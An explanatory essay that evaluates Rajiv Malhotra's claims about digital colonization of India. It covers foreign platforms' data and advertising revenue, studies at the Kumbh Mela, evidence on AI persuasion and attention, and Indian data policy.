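# Rajiv Malhotra on digital colonization, data extraction and Indian sovereignty

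## Who is Rajiv Malhotra, and what does he mean by digital colonization?

Rajiv Malhotra (born 1950) is an Indian-American author who writes about Indian civilization, religion and artificial intelligence. He uses "digital colonization" to describe how he thinks countries without their own AI industry come to depend on the United States and China, whose companies hold the data, platforms and profits. He thinks India is heading that way. He made this case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power: 5 Battlegrounds*, which was published in 2020, according to his biography, and reviewed from early 2021.

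Rajiv Malhotra studied physics at St. Stephen's College in Delhi and then computer science at Syracuse University in the United States. According to his official biography, he specialized in AI in the 1970s, had a corporate career in America, founded and ran IT companies in 20 countries, and left business in the early 1990s. In 1994 he set up the Infinity Foundation, a nonprofit in Princeton, New Jersey, which has since made more than 400 grants for research, education and community work, some of them to major American universities.

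Malhotra is much better known for his criticism of Western scholars of India than for his writing about computers. In a 2002 essay he attacked Wendy Doniger, a historian of religion at the University of Chicago, and scholars close to her for reading Indian culture through Freudian psychoanalysis. In later books he argues that American departments of South Asian studies judge India by European standards, dwell on its internal divisions and so help people who want it to break up. He attributes this to "Western universalism", his term for treating Western history and values as the standard for everyone. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has described the campaign that followed the 2002 essay as a war by the Hindu right on American scholars. Some of the academics he has attacked concede that he has valid points but say his rhetoric works to silence unorthodox views.

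Many writers describe Malhotra as a proponent of Hindutva, or Hindu nationalism. Hindutva is the doctrine that Hindu culture is the foundation of Indian nationhood, and it is the ideology of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which came to power nationally in 2014. Its opponents say it treats Muslims and Christians as lesser members of the nation. Malhotra's AI book reflects these politics. He lists evangelists, Islamists and Maoists among the groups that might use AI to pull India apart, and he wants Indian AI to rest on a shared national story, or "grand narrative", with Vedic roots. But he also criticizes the government. He finds its response to AI weak and late, and in one interview he accused Yogi Adityanath, the BJP chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, of a serious blunder for letting foreigners study the crowds at a Hindu pilgrimage. His claims about who owns India's software and phones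 don't depend on his view of Hinduism, so a reader can test them separately.

### The book and its five battlegrounds

Malhotra divides the book into five conflicts that he believes AI is making worse. The first is over jobs and the gap between rich and poor, and the second is the contest between the United States and China for world power. In the third, digital companies gain psychological control over their users, who hand over memory, judgement and choice to machines (he calls the result "moronization"). The fourth is metaphysical. He fears that successful AI lends credibility to the idea that a person is only a biological machine, which conflicts with the Indian philosophies that put consciousness first. The fifth is over India's future, where he sees the other four meeting. Malhotra uses "AI" to include semiconductors, quantum computing, 5G, robotics, aerospace and more, so his claim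 that India trails China in AI by at least a decade covers most of advanced technology.

### How a country becomes a digital colony

Rajiv Malhotra defines digital colonization in the second battleground of *The 5 Battlegrounds*, a set of page-numbered excerpts from the book. The core of the definition is on pages 107 to 113.

Malhotra argues that the countries with the biggest databases, the largest budgets and the most experience of putting AI systems to use will build the best systems, and that the profits will fund their next round of investment. A country that starts late therefore falls further behind, and Malhotra calls the gap "practically impossible to close". Meanwhile it loses its one advantage, cheap labour, because automation removes most low-level factory work. Eventually it gives up the race and buys what it needs from the leaders. It also exports its raw data to them for free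 and buys it back as finished products. His model is the Industrial Revolution, which let Britain overtake its European rivals and build the largest empire in the world.

Malhotra gives Zimbabwe as his example of a colony in the making. He says its government signed a deal to give the Chinese company CloudWalk facial-recognition data on Zimbabwe's citizens in exchange for surveillance technology. He expects China to tighten its hold over large parts of Africa and Latin America, and over Pakistan.

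He has good figures for the concentration itself. He quotes a 2019 report by UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, which found that the United States and China had at least three quarters of the world's cloud computing business and 90 per cent of the market value of the 70 largest digital platforms. Together with Japan, they filed 78 per cent of all AI patents. He also cites a forecast by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that AI would raise world output by up to 14 per cent, or almost $16 trillion, by 2030, and an estimate that China aims to capture about $7 trillion of that.

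These numbers show that two countries were far ahead in 2019, but not that nobody can catch up. The best counterexample is China, which Malhotra discusses in the same chapter. He writes that its people had lived in poverty for generations by the end of the Second World War, and that it then picked its target industries, kept foreign platforms out and built its own. So a latecomer did close much of the gap. Malhotra can fairly claim only that a latecomer with neither a long-term plan nor some protection for its own firms will probably stay behind. That is still a serious warning about policy for India, which in his account has neither, but calling it impossible to catch up overstates the problem.

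### Why he thinks India is already dependent

From page 278, Malhotra describes the foreign technology that Indians use. India has the second-largest number of internet users in the world and some of the largest user bases of Facebook, WhatsApp, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. The network equipment is largely American and European, and the handsets are mainly Chinese. He sums this up by saying that Indians buy Chinese hardware to reach American platforms. Foreign companies that assemble their phones in India still control the research, engineering and intellectual property.

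He is equally critical of deals that Indian companies announce as national achievements. When Reliance Jio, a large Indian telecom company, said it would build a smartphone operating system with Google on top of Android, Malhotra asked who would control the source code and concluded that the deal would lock Jio into long-term dependence. Google's control comes from its app store, its other services and its power to decide when new versions appear, rather than from the source code, since it publishes Android's core code and any phone maker may copy and change it. That control is still real, so his conclusion about dependence mostly holds.

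Malhotra says Indian engineers helped build the global internet, but as employees and contractors of the companies that own it. Some have risen to run those companies, but not to own them. He explains why this troubles him with a story in *Exporting manpower and importing technology*, a chapter excerpt that he also published separately. A contractor recruits poor villagers from Bihar, one of India's poorest states, and brings them to Delhi as construction labourers. When the building is finished, it belongs entirely to the client, and the labourers have to look for the next site. The contractor, who added little, makes a handsome profit. At first everybody is pleased. The men send money home, perhaps buy a scooter or a smartphone, and their village admires them as heroes and good marriage prospects. It becomes clear only over the years that their work has earned them nothing lasting.

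The labourers in the story are India's programmers, the contractor is the Indian outsourcing firm, and the client is the American company that ends up owning the software. Economists call this kind of business labour arbitrage: a firm hires where wages are low and sells the work where wages are high. Malhotra accepts that it brought quick employment and trained a workforce. He gives three reasons why it can't last:

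- It works only while Indian wages stay well below American ones, and holding wages down drives the best engineers abroad.
- Other poor countries can enter the same trade and underbid India.
- Client countries tighten their immigration laws to protect their own workers, so India's main export hangs on someone else's domestic politics.

The story shows the difference between earning a wage and owning a share, which statistics on export earnings can easily hide. It fits outsourcing less well in two ways. First, the contractor is Indian, as are the big outsourcing firms, so a good part of the complaint is about how Indian companies treat Indian workers. Malhotra partly concedes this when he says the middlemen should not grow rich at the workers' expense. Second, a programmer, unlike a bricklayer, may learn enough on the job to start a company.

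Malhotra acknowledges that India has AI start-ups, but he says foreign investors fund many of them and absorb the successful ones. He says that even founders with Indian money often plan from the start to sell to a foreign technology giant. His examples are Halli Labs and Sigmoid Labs, both of which Google bought. Two purchases are weak evidence of a national pattern, and Sigmoid Labs is a doubtful example of an AI start-up because it was best known for an app that tells passengers where their train is. Malhotra says other Indian start-ups merely copy Uber, Amazon or Airbnb.

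The bricklayer comparison doesn't fit founders who sell their companies, because they own something and get paid for it. Malhotra acknowledges that such sales have made hundreds of instant millionaires, many of them in India. His objection must be that the nation loses even when the individual gains, and he says this elsewhere in the book, where he separates Indians' personal success from the power of India's institutions. His one strong argument for this is that the Indian public paid for these engineers' education, while foreign multinationals collect the intellectual property. Whether that makes India worse off on balance depends on what comes back in wages, investment and returning talent, which he leaves out. He also names Bengaluru alongside Silicon Valley as a place where the new AI jobs will gather. If so, part of the divide he describes is within India, rather than between India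 and other countries.

Malhotra expects AI to repeat the outsourcing pattern. He complains that the main opportunity Indian planners have found in AI is supplying labour to foreign clients, and that their budget is tiny compared with those of the United States and China.

### A forecast or a description?

Malhotra's wording varies on how far digital colonization has progressed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power Quotes*, a collection of passages that readers have posted on Goodreads, he presents the Indian half of the book as a "thought experiment" and says that if the present trajectory continues, India "could be heading toward re-colonization", this time under the United States, China or both. On page 107, he writes that digital colonization of the world is "already underway". On page 303, he hedges twice, describing "a risk that India is already well on its way", but on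 page 349 he states without hedging that the platforms "are recolonizing India". He also writes on page 143 that India is "far too large and complex to become a satellite" of either power, which is hard to reconcile with the other passages.

Most of the passages fit together if Malhotra means that India is being colonized but is not yet a colony. Page 143 still doesn't fit unless a satellite is worse than a digital colony, and on page 107 he uses "colonies or satellites" as if they were much the same.

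Malhotra argues for two claims with facts and reasoning. The first is that India now depends on foreign companies for its phones, its platforms and much of its engineers' employment. The second is that, if nothing changes, this dependence will deepen until Indians have little say over it. Anyone can check the first claim. The second, described as a thought experiment, is a projection of a trend. It depends on the assumption that latecomers cannot catch up, which China's history puts in doubt. It is also hard to prove wrong, because the passages containing the forecast give no date and no measure of how much foreign ownership would make India a colony rather than a customer. Malhotra also states flatly that the platforms are recolonizing India. Market share alone does not support that statement, which also depends on his account of how the platforms profile and steer their users and on his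 comparison of them with the East India Company.

### The theme after 2020

Malhotra has returned to the subject several times, mostly in passing. *Snakes in the Ganga* (2022), which he wrote with Vijaya Viswanathan, is about Harvard University and critical race theory, an American school of thought on race and law. They bring up AI to warn that whoever controls it will rebuild society after activists have torn it down. Malhotra also applies the labour argument to scholarship instead of software. According to the biography's summary of the book, he describes Harvard as the guru of the world and Indians as its students, coolies and soldiers.

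OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Malhotra responded within weeks. Jagannathan (2023), in *Does ChatGPT Have Anti-Hindu Bias?*, quotes a tweet in which Malhotra complained that the chatbot would joke about Krishna but not about Jesus or Muhammad, and added that he had pointed out such bias in his AI book two years earlier. This complaint concerns Western universalism in software, not who owns the data or keeps the profits.

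*The Power of Future Machines* (2023), a collection of essays that Malhotra edited with T. N. Sudarshan and Manogna Sastry, is the nearest thing to a sequel. According to a review in *Organiser*, a weekly close to the Hindu nationalist movement, Malhotra discusses in the first chapter who will gain from new technology and who will be left behind. Another contributor, Ruchir Sharma, wrote the chapter on AI and colonization. A third, Valina Tchakarova, is more hopeful than Malhotra and thinks India's population, engineers and government commitment could make it a major player. Sastry has said the book took more than two years to complete, so much of the work on it must predate ChatGPT.

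In the two 2024 books, "colonization" refers more to culture. *The Battle for Consciousness Theory* warns that AI scientists are taking over Indian ideas about the mind and erasing their origin. *Who Is Raising Your Children?* is about what the biography calls "woke colonization", foreign influence on Indian children through schools, media and educational technology. Other titles on Malhotra's website concern Sanskrit, American schools and the mind sciences. The clearest sign that he still holds the older view is *India Is Losing the AI War*, an undated episode of the Bharatvaarta podcast with him as the guest. Its blurb describes India as "sleepwalking into a new era of digital and ideological colonization" and mentions the failure to build Indian AI platforms, but those are the programme's words and not necessarily his.

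Malhotra's detailed case predates ChatGPT, and little that he has said about generative AI since 2024 is easy to find. In 2020 he was concerned above all with the scale of a platform's records about its own users, and he argued that India, with its hundreds of millions of users, was giving away something only it had. But language models learn in large part from text that is open to anyone on the web, and what is scarce is computing power and the money to pay for it. This weakens his point that Indian data is the prize but strengthens his point about budgets, since a country can hold a great deal of data and still be unable to afford the machines.

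## How does he say data and attention are taken from India, and is he right?

Malhotra describes a cycle in which Indians give companies such as Google and Facebook data about themselves in exchange for free email, search or social networking. The companies record what each person clicks, watches and buys, and use this to train a model that predicts how that person will respond. The model then selects whatever will hold the user's attention, and advertisers pay to reach the people most likely to act on their messages. In *AI & Its Social Impact*, Malhotra says this made the companies the richest in the world. They spend the money on better models, which bring in more users and more data.

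On page 165 of the book, Rajiv Malhotra describes how the models learn, using software that scores how likely a user is to be distracted from reading something, tries out pop-ups, and stores the ones that worked. Online shops exploit the same weaknesses when they warn that there are "only three items left."

Most of this is an ordinary description of the advertising business. UNCTAD's *Digital Economy Report 2019* (2019) gives much the same account, in which a platform sits between its users and so can record everything they do there. Malhotra goes further when he calls the transfer a theft from the country and says the models end up controlling the people they describe.

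### Raw data out, finished products in

Malhotra calls the exchange of free raw data for finished products perhaps the most egregious economic exploitation today, and writes on page 113 that foreigners have "pilfered" the data of poor countries. He says rich countries complain loudly about stolen intellectual property but have avoided treating data as intellectual property. This double standard is less clear than he thinks, because patents and copyright protect things that somebody invented or wrote, which does not describe a log of a phone's location.

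Trade statistics can't settle the matter, since nobody records a price for data transferred for free. UNCTAD's *Digital economy and technology* has the closest figures: in 2025 developed economies sold almost $4.2 trillion of services that can be delivered over a network, compared with $1.3 trillion from developing economies. But these totals include insurance, engineering, consultancy and India's own software exports.

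The colonial comparison is also wrong about what is sold back to Indians. They use Google Search and Instagram for free. Businesses that want Indian customers buy the advertising, and shoppers pay for it indirectly through prices.

Malhotra correctly quotes UNCTAD's 2019 figures on concentration. The United States and China had 90 per cent of the largest platforms' market value, Europe had 4 per cent, and Africa and Latin America together had 1 per cent. According to Financial Nigeria's *US, China make 90 pct of market cap. of world's largest digital*, UNCTAD repeated the 90 per cent figure in 2021 and added that the two countries had half of the world's largest data centres.

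UNCTAD's newer figures measure other things, but they also show concentration. UNCTAD's *Highly concentrated digital markets put consumers at risk* reports that the five biggest digital multinationals' share of sales rose from 21 per cent in 2017 to 48 per cent in 2025. Trade Treasury Payments reports that 57 of the top 100 digital multinationals have their headquarters in the United States. UN Geneva's *AI's $4.8 trillion future* (2025) reports that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, do 40 per cent of the world's private research and development. So the concentration that worried Malhotra has not eased. None of these figures shows how much of the wealth comes from Indian data, though, and what the companies earn in India is a better guide to that.

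### What Google and Meta earn from Indians

According to their filings, Google's Indian subsidiary billed advertisers about 312 billion rupees in the year to March 2024, and the Indian subsidiary of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, billed about 227 billion. The total of 539 billion rupees, or roughly $6.5 billion, was about 670 rupees, or $8, for each of India's roughly 800 million internet users.

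Most of the money went abroad because the subsidiaries resell advertising space that belongs to their foreign parents. Meta's subsidiary reported only about 30 billion rupees of revenue as its own. This is good evidence for Malhotra's argument. Some money does come back to India. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said in May 2025 that YouTube had paid Indian creators and media companies more than 210 billion rupees over three years, though part of that came from viewers outside India.

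Revenue per user is harder for him to explain. In the last quarter of 2023, the last for which Meta published regional figures, Facebook earned about $68 per user in the United States and Canada and $5.50 in Asia and the Pacific. If the data itself were the source of the value, an Indian's data should be worth about as much as an American's, or more, since Malhotra often stresses that India's diversity is unmatched. Advertisers pay to reach people with money to spend. India matters to these companies because it has so many users and because those users may become richer.

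### Has India lost anything?

An economist would object that Google's knowledge of Indian shoppers takes nothing from India, because data, unlike cotton, can be copied and kept by both sides. The reply is that Indian companies can't copy these records, because they sit on Google's servers. India therefore gives up the chance to be the one who holds them. This matters because, as UNCTAD says, every additional user makes a platform more attractive and harder to compete with.

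Users also get something in return. UNCTAD's table of effects lists better connections, more choice and lower prices, and small businesses reach customers they could not otherwise find. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a month, and the median answer was between $40 and $50, far more than Facebook earned from them in advertising. Malhotra would say this shows that users are hooked, and there is some evidence for that. When Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks, the participants became slightly happier, and afterwards they used it less and put a lower price on it. Still, people who find a service useful and somewhat addictive are not in the position of a colony's peasants, who had no choice about paying tax.

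The strongest objection to the word "pilfered" is that raw data is worth little without skill and computing power. UNCTAD says value is created when someone turns data into "digital intelligence" and sells it. Malhotra partly agrees. On page 303 he complains that most of India's data sits unorganized in the files of ministries that don't coordinate, and data in that state earns no money for anyone.

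Banerjea's *Tech Leaders Discussion on Rajiv Malhotra's AI Book* summarizes a panel where three Indian technologists argued over this with Malhotra. M. Vidyasagar, who used to run the Indian defence ministry's AI laboratory, was the least worried. He said that AI tools are open source, so Indians can keep using them whatever foreigners do. He wanted the government to provide networks and Indian-language interfaces rather than write an AI policy. Malhotra answered that IBM's Watson was not open and that Microsoft had just obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. He expected "technology imperialism", in which Indians would get the technology at a price set by its owner.

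Shailesh Kumar, chief data scientist at Reliance Jio, agreed with Malhotra on this and called open source a façade. He said Google could give away TensorFlow, its software for building AI models, because nobody else had Google's data. But he blamed Indians for the dependence, for not trying to build their own companies at any level from chips to AI. He also thought platforms could help the small traders Malhotra worries about, for example by managing stock for corner shops. P. R. Kumar, an engineer at Texas A&M University, thought India could manage machine learning and face recognition. He worried much more that it had no significant chip factory, which would cost $5 billion to begin with.

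Vidyasagar's position looks better now. Meta, DeepSeek and others have since published capable language models that anyone can download, so an Indian company no longer needs Google's records to start work. It still needs a great many chips, as P. R. Kumar pointed out.

In *The threats of 'Western Universalism'*, Ajit Balakrishnan (2021) mostly summarizes the book's claims about platforms, though as the founder of the Indian web portal Rediff he might have been expected to test them. He says Malhotra's background in computing makes his view "worth a careful read", repeats the warning about a nation of "Happy Morons", and disputes almost nothing.

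### The Kumbh Mela

Malhotra's most specific Indian case is the Kumbh Mela, a Hindu bathing festival that draws tens of millions of people to the Ganges at Prayagraj (formerly Allahabad) in Uttar Pradesh. In an interview that Abhivardhan and Bhattacharyya published in a law journal as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power*, he says the crowd's mixture of genes, languages and incomes makes it a small model of the world, and therefore valuable for training algorithms. He says he can't understand why Adityanath's state government let foreigners study it for free when Indian universities could have done the work, and that he had briefed Adityanath in person beforehand.

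The journal's editors added "2017" in brackets, but Prayagraj held no Kumbh that year. It held Kumbhs in 2013, 2019 and 2025. Adityanath took office in 2017, so Malhotra probably means the preparations for 2019.

The best-documented foreign study is older and took place under a different chief minister. Nearly 50 people from Harvard went to the 2013 festival and brought back thousands of patient records, water samples and measurements of the tent city, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Lessons of a temporary city*. Tarun Khanna of Harvard Business School said the group was also amassing what they believed to be the biggest set of cellphone data ever, from a large Indian telecom company. He said Google and Cisco were interested, and that legal and political questions in India were still open.

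This closely resembles what Malhotra fears, but the resulting paper is less alarming. In *Social and Spatial Clustering of People at Humanity's Largest Gathering*, Barnett, Khanna and Onnela (2016) used records of 146 million texts and 245 million calls to estimate that 61 million people attended. They also found that pilgrims from states with few people present kept more closely together. They say that caller identities were anonymized and that the operator gave them only summary statistics, including daily counts of customers at each phone tower and information on who was in contact with whom. They published the results where anyone in India can read them. It is hard to see what national asset India lost, although nobody seems to have asked the pilgrims for their consent.

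Malhotra attacked the Harvard project at the time, but data was a small part of his complaint. In Organiser (2015) he predicted that it would bring in feminist groups looking for victims, studies of caste, environmental campaigns and missionaries. He did object to Harvard's word "mapping", because British officials had mapped India's people and religions to control them. By 2021 the same suspicion had become an argument about big data. He connects the two on page 303 of the book, where he says colonial scholarship on India was surveillance that built models of the population. In *Snakes in the Ganga* he extends the suspicion to Indian universities and to the rich Indians who fund Harvard, but the publisher's summary is about imported ideas and does not mention data.

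Only part of what happened in 2019 is known. The state government invited 12 institutions, including Harvard, Stanford, MIT and some Indian ones, to study the preparations, according to Swarajya's *With preparations in full swing, Yogi Adityanath government invites the world's best*. The government gave a research grant to an Indian business school, IIM Bangalore, as Malhotra says it should have.

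Foreign companies came closer to the data than foreign professors did. The London-based consulting firm EY says in *How ancient traditions extend their reach via digital transformation* that it mapped the festival site, measured the mood of social media posts about the festival, and managed relations between the festival authority and the body that set up a surveillance centre with 1,100 cameras. The Government of India's *Implementation of Integrated Command & Control Center (ICCC) in Prayagraj City* (2019) dates the contract for the centre to August 2018. Software counted people at the bathing places and alerted the police when density passed 2.5 people per square metre. Officials don't name the contractor in that document, but they call the dashboard "CKC", Cisco's abbreviation for its Kinetic for Cities product, so American software was probably involved.

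Malhotra is right that Adityanath's government invited foreigners in, but there is no public evidence that it gave any of them the raw data, or that anyone trained a commercial AI system on it. Malhotra's warning did not have much effect. Banerjee (2025), in *Harvard, Stanford to study Maha Kumbh*, reports that both universities returned to study the 2025 festival, along with at least seven Indian institutions. In February 2026, *AI Agents for Kumbh Mela* (Dhavse, Gedam and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes Maharashtra officials and an MIT researcher, proposed giving every pilgrim a personal AI agent at the 2027 festival in Nashik. These agents would collect far more intimate data than phone towers do, and the terms for keeping that data deserve the scrutiny Malhotra wanted for Prayagraj.

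### Profiling, persuasion and "moronization"

Malhotra treats three claims about attention as one, though each needs different evidence. Platforms certainly profile their users, since they sell advertising on that basis. He also claims that the profiles let platforms change what people believe or how they vote, and that the whole process makes people stupid. Both of these claims are much less certain.

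Malhotra tells sceptics that manipulation works because the Russians "hacked" the 2016 American election using Facebook and Cambridge Analytica. This merges two separate affairs. Cambridge Analytica was a British consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's campaign and had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users without their proper consent. The Russians worked from a troll farm in St Petersburg and posed as Americans online. The taking of the data is well established, and Facebook said that over half a million Indians may have been affected. There is no such firm evidence that voters were swayed. Britain's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica's methods were mostly standard. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) matched survey answers from about 1,500 Americans to the Russian posts in their Twitter feeds, and found no measurable link between seeing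 the posts and any change in attitudes or voting.

Experiments on personalized messages give mixed results. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017) showed Facebook advertisements to more than 3.5 million people and found that matching the wording to a person's personality raised purchases by up to 50 per cent compared with mismatched wording. The relative gain was large, but very few people bought anything, and the products were things like cosmetics. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) tested political messages, which GPT-4 wrote for 8,587 people, tailoring some to the reader's age, politics and other traits. The messages did persuade people, but the tailored ones worked no better than the rest.

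Conversation may be different. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81 per cent higher than in a debate between two people. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human. But in a much larger study, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues, and found that personalizing the argument added less than one percentage point on average. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive. The most persuasive models also made more false statements.

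This evidence supports Malhotra's fear that people's opinions can be manipulated better than it supports his account of how. He thought the power came from a secret psychological profile of each user, built from years of clicks. In the largest test so far, such profiles add little, and a well-trained chatbot can shift a stranger's opinion without one. The Cambridge Analytica case therefore shows data being taken without permission, but it is weak evidence of mind control. None of these experiments took place in India, and an effect measured after one conversation may not last until polling day.

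Malhotra also makes a broader charge, which he calls "moronization". On page 161 he says that memory and attention are wasting away because people look everything up, and that this is unlikely to reverse. At a conference in 2021 he described the perfect "moron" as someone who lets Netflix choose the film and a network choose the date and the holiday. But letting Netflix choose a film doesn't mean a person has lost the ability to choose one.

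There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that digital tools can weaken skills and attention. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils GPT-4 for practice in mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems than pupils without one, but scored 17 per cent lower in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. Noah Castelo and colleagues (2025) blocked the internet on people's phones for two weeks, and their sustained attention improved by about as much as it normally declines over ten years of ageing. In these studies a change in design or a two-week break undid much of the damage, which is hard to reconcile with his view that the damage can't be reversed.

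### Free chatbots for India

American AI companies have repeated the first step of Malhotra's cycle in India almost exactly as he described it. In July 2025 Perplexity, an AI search company, offered a free year of its paid service to the 360 million customers of the Indian telecom company Airtel. At the end of October Google began giving Jio customers 18 months of its paid Gemini plan, starting with those aged 18 to 25. Days later OpenAI made ChatGPT Go, its cheaper subscription, free for a year to anyone in India who signed up.

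The standard terms let all three companies use customers' conversations to improve their models unless the customer switches this off. Google also has people read a sample of Gemini chats, and it may keep those for up to three years. When Malhotra wrote in 2020 that Indians were "supplying precious data to train foreign AI systems", he mostly meant systems that choose posts and advertisements, but the claim is now literally true. Questions in Hindi or Tamil, with users' corrections of wrong answers, are also scarcer than click data and more useful for training a language model.

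Advertising, which funds the other steps, was missing at first. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would begin testing advertisements in the free and Go versions of ChatGPT in the United States, while promising not to sell conversations to advertisers. Malhotra had said that an emotionally skilled machine would learn about users, win their trust, give them intimate advice, keep them company and finally steer them. A chatbot can already do the first four, and the persuasion experiments suggest it could also steer users if its owner wanted it to. But Indian users can turn off the training setting in a minute or switch to a rival's chatbot, and for now the companies are losing money on these customers.

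## What does he want India to do, and how much of it has India done?

In his AI book, Malhotra mostly diagnoses problems, and he ends by promising a sequel with concrete ideas for leaping ten to twenty years ahead. His remedies are scattered across the book, an interview and a few articles. He wants India to charge for its data, give the work on that data to Indian institutions, build its own platforms, and base them on an Indian grand narrative. India now trains its own models, but it has hardly begun to charge foreigners for data.

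### Charging for data

In *AI & Its Social Impact*, Malhotra says communities should get a share of the profit when companies use their data to make better algorithms. He compares data to medicinal plants. In his example, a drug company learns that people in the Amazon treat a disease with a certain plant. It isolates the active molecule, patents it and sells the medicine back to them. Malhotra says the community can claim a percentage of the profit under international law, even though it never patented anything.

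The law he means is probably the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which entitles countries to negotiate a share but doesn't fix one. The United States, where most of the platforms are based, never ratified it. In a well-known Indian case from the 1990s, a state botanical institute in Kerala developed a tonic from a plant that members of the Kani tribe had shown its scientists, and gave the Kani half of the licence fee and royalties. The sums were small, and Kani from other villages complained that nobody had consulted them.

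The comparison is weaker for data because the tonic can't be made without that plant, while a company could drop one district's records from its training data and the model would work about as well. India as a whole might still have bargaining power that a single district lacks. In the same interview, Malhotra also asks why India gives the data away "at all", which would mean banning its export rather than charging for it, and he doesn't choose between the two.

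India came closest to his idea in 2020. A government committee led by Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, proposed rules for non-personal data, meaning data that doesn't identify an individual, such as traffic or crop records. Large companies would have had to register as data businesses and share some of their data with Indian start-ups and public bodies. Communities could have used a trustee to claim rights in data about themselves. Malhotra's idea differs in that he wants foreigners to pay for the data.

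Burman (2020) objected that India was rushing into a "licence-permit raj" for data, a reference to the permits that businesses needed for almost everything before the reforms of 1991. He wanted the state to regulate concrete problems instead of building a bureaucracy around potential ones. The committee narrowed its plan within months, and the government never made it law. A draft policy in 2022 only encouraged companies to share data. But Mishra and Agarwal, in *The emerging framework for non-personal data protection in India*, find that Indian policy still treats non-personal data mainly as a national economic resource that should help domestic companies.

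The law India passed, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, is about privacy. A company needs a person's consent, or another lawful ground, to use digital data about them, but it doesn't have to pay them. Data may leave India unless the government has restricted transfers to the country concerned, whereas a 2018 draft would have made companies keep a copy in India. The Act also doesn't cover personal data that people have made public themselves, so a foreign company can train a model on an Indian's public posts without asking. The government issued the detailed rules only in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to meet most of their duties. Suri's *India's Data Is a National Asset. The Law Is Starting to Agree* calls Indian data sovereignty a legal promise without real enforcement.

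The closest proposal to Malhotra's plant royalty covers books, music and journalism. In December 2025 a commerce ministry committee proposed letting AI developers train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, but requiring them to pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would pass it on to the creators. India has some leverage because, according to The Northlines, the committee's working paper ranks it second only to the United States as a source of revenue for companies like OpenAI. Critics say that a model distils its training material into patterns, so a charge on all revenue overstates what any book contributed to an answer. The royalty would go to creators rather than to India, and Indian developers would owe it too.

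### Who would own India's data?

Malhotra writes of poor countries' "native data" and of India's "national assets", but he doesn't say who would collect the money. Payments to individuals would be trivial. Google and Meta together bill advertisers about $8 a year per Indian internet user, so even half of that would be $4. If a community collected the money, somebody would have to decide who belongs to it and who speaks for it, which the Kani couldn't settle over one plant.

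That leaves the state as the owner, as his language suggests. The Indian state already holds the fingerprints and iris scans of more than a billion people in its Aadhaar identity system, and the 2023 Act lets it exempt its own agencies. The Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that privacy is a fundamental right, which protects people from their own government as well as from Google. Malhotra complains on page 303 of the book about "foolish officials and politicians" who give data away, so it is hard to see why he would trust them to own it.

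Payment works better when somebody has done identifiable work. Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026) describes Karya, an Indian company that recruits people to record speech in their own dialects to train models. Karya says it pays them well above the local minimum wage, plus a royalty when it resells their recordings. Its co-founder Manu Chopra says he wants to avoid a system in which "communities contribute data and someone else makes all the money". Malhotra's complaint is very similar, but Karya addresses it through a contract between a company and a speaker, which doesn't require national ownership.

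### Universities and defence money

Malhotra's second proposal grew out of his anger about the Kumbh Mela. He says India should invite five or ten of its own universities to bid for such work.

Indian universities now do a good deal of it. In Project Vaani, the Indian Institute of Science shows people pictures of a local temple, bridge or river and records them talking about it. According to Shaastra, project leader Prasanta Ghosh chose this over having people read aloud because reading requires literacy and hides the differences between districts. His team has covered 160 districts. IIT Bombay leads BharatGen, a government-funded group that has built an assistant for Maharashtra's administrative orders in Marathi and English. At IIT Delhi, Manabendra Saharia's laboratory has published a landslide map of India and trained a small model on data from the Indian space agency.

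These Indian projects are open to foreigners. Google funds Project Vaani, which publishes its recordings for anyone to use, and Saharia worked with Nvidia, the American chipmaker. Malhotra would presumably object, but a small laboratory benefits from the money and tools, and if it restricted access to its recordings, Indian start-ups would lose access too.

He also wants the defence ministry to fund university research, as the Pentagon does. As a student in America in the 1970s, he got security clearance to attend meetings there with his professor. He admires DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, because it coordinates research and leaves most manufacturing to private companies, while India's equivalent ties up its resources in manufacturing. He credits American defence money with the internet, driverless cars, fibre optics and the transistor. He is right about the internet and largely right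 about driverless cars. But Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947 as part of a telephone company's own research, and Charles Kao did his work on optical fibre at an English laboratory looking for a better way to carry telephone calls.

India has adopted part of this. In 2022 the government set aside a quarter of the defence research budget for private industry, start-ups and universities, and in 2025 it approved a fund of one trillion rupees for private research in general. The larger problem is that India spends too little on research in total, about 0.6 per cent of its national income, against more than 2.5 per cent in China and about 3.5 per cent in the United States. Sending the money through the defence ministry doesn't buy more research, and it may bring secrecy that keeps the results from civilian companies.

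### Indian platforms

Malhotra's third proposal is for India to build its own platforms and control their source code. The Reliance Jio phone he had criticized went on sale in 2021 with a version of Android that Google helped build, so he was right about the arrangement.

The ban on Chinese apps is a better test of what protection can do. In June 2020, after Chinese troops killed 20 Indian soldiers in a border clash, India banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, which had about 200 million Indian users. Rajiv Malhotra calls the ban "good" on page 353 but says it was a defensive reaction to the conflict, not a strategy for getting ahead in AI. He was right about that too. Several Indian companies launched short-video apps, but Instagram and YouTube brought out their own versions within months and took much of the audience, so protection against China alone mostly helped American companies.

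India's greatest success, its public instant-payment system UPI, also relies on foreign-controlled apps. UPI is entirely Indian and handles billions of payments a month, but Indians make about four fifths of those payments through Google Pay and Walmart-controlled PhonePe.

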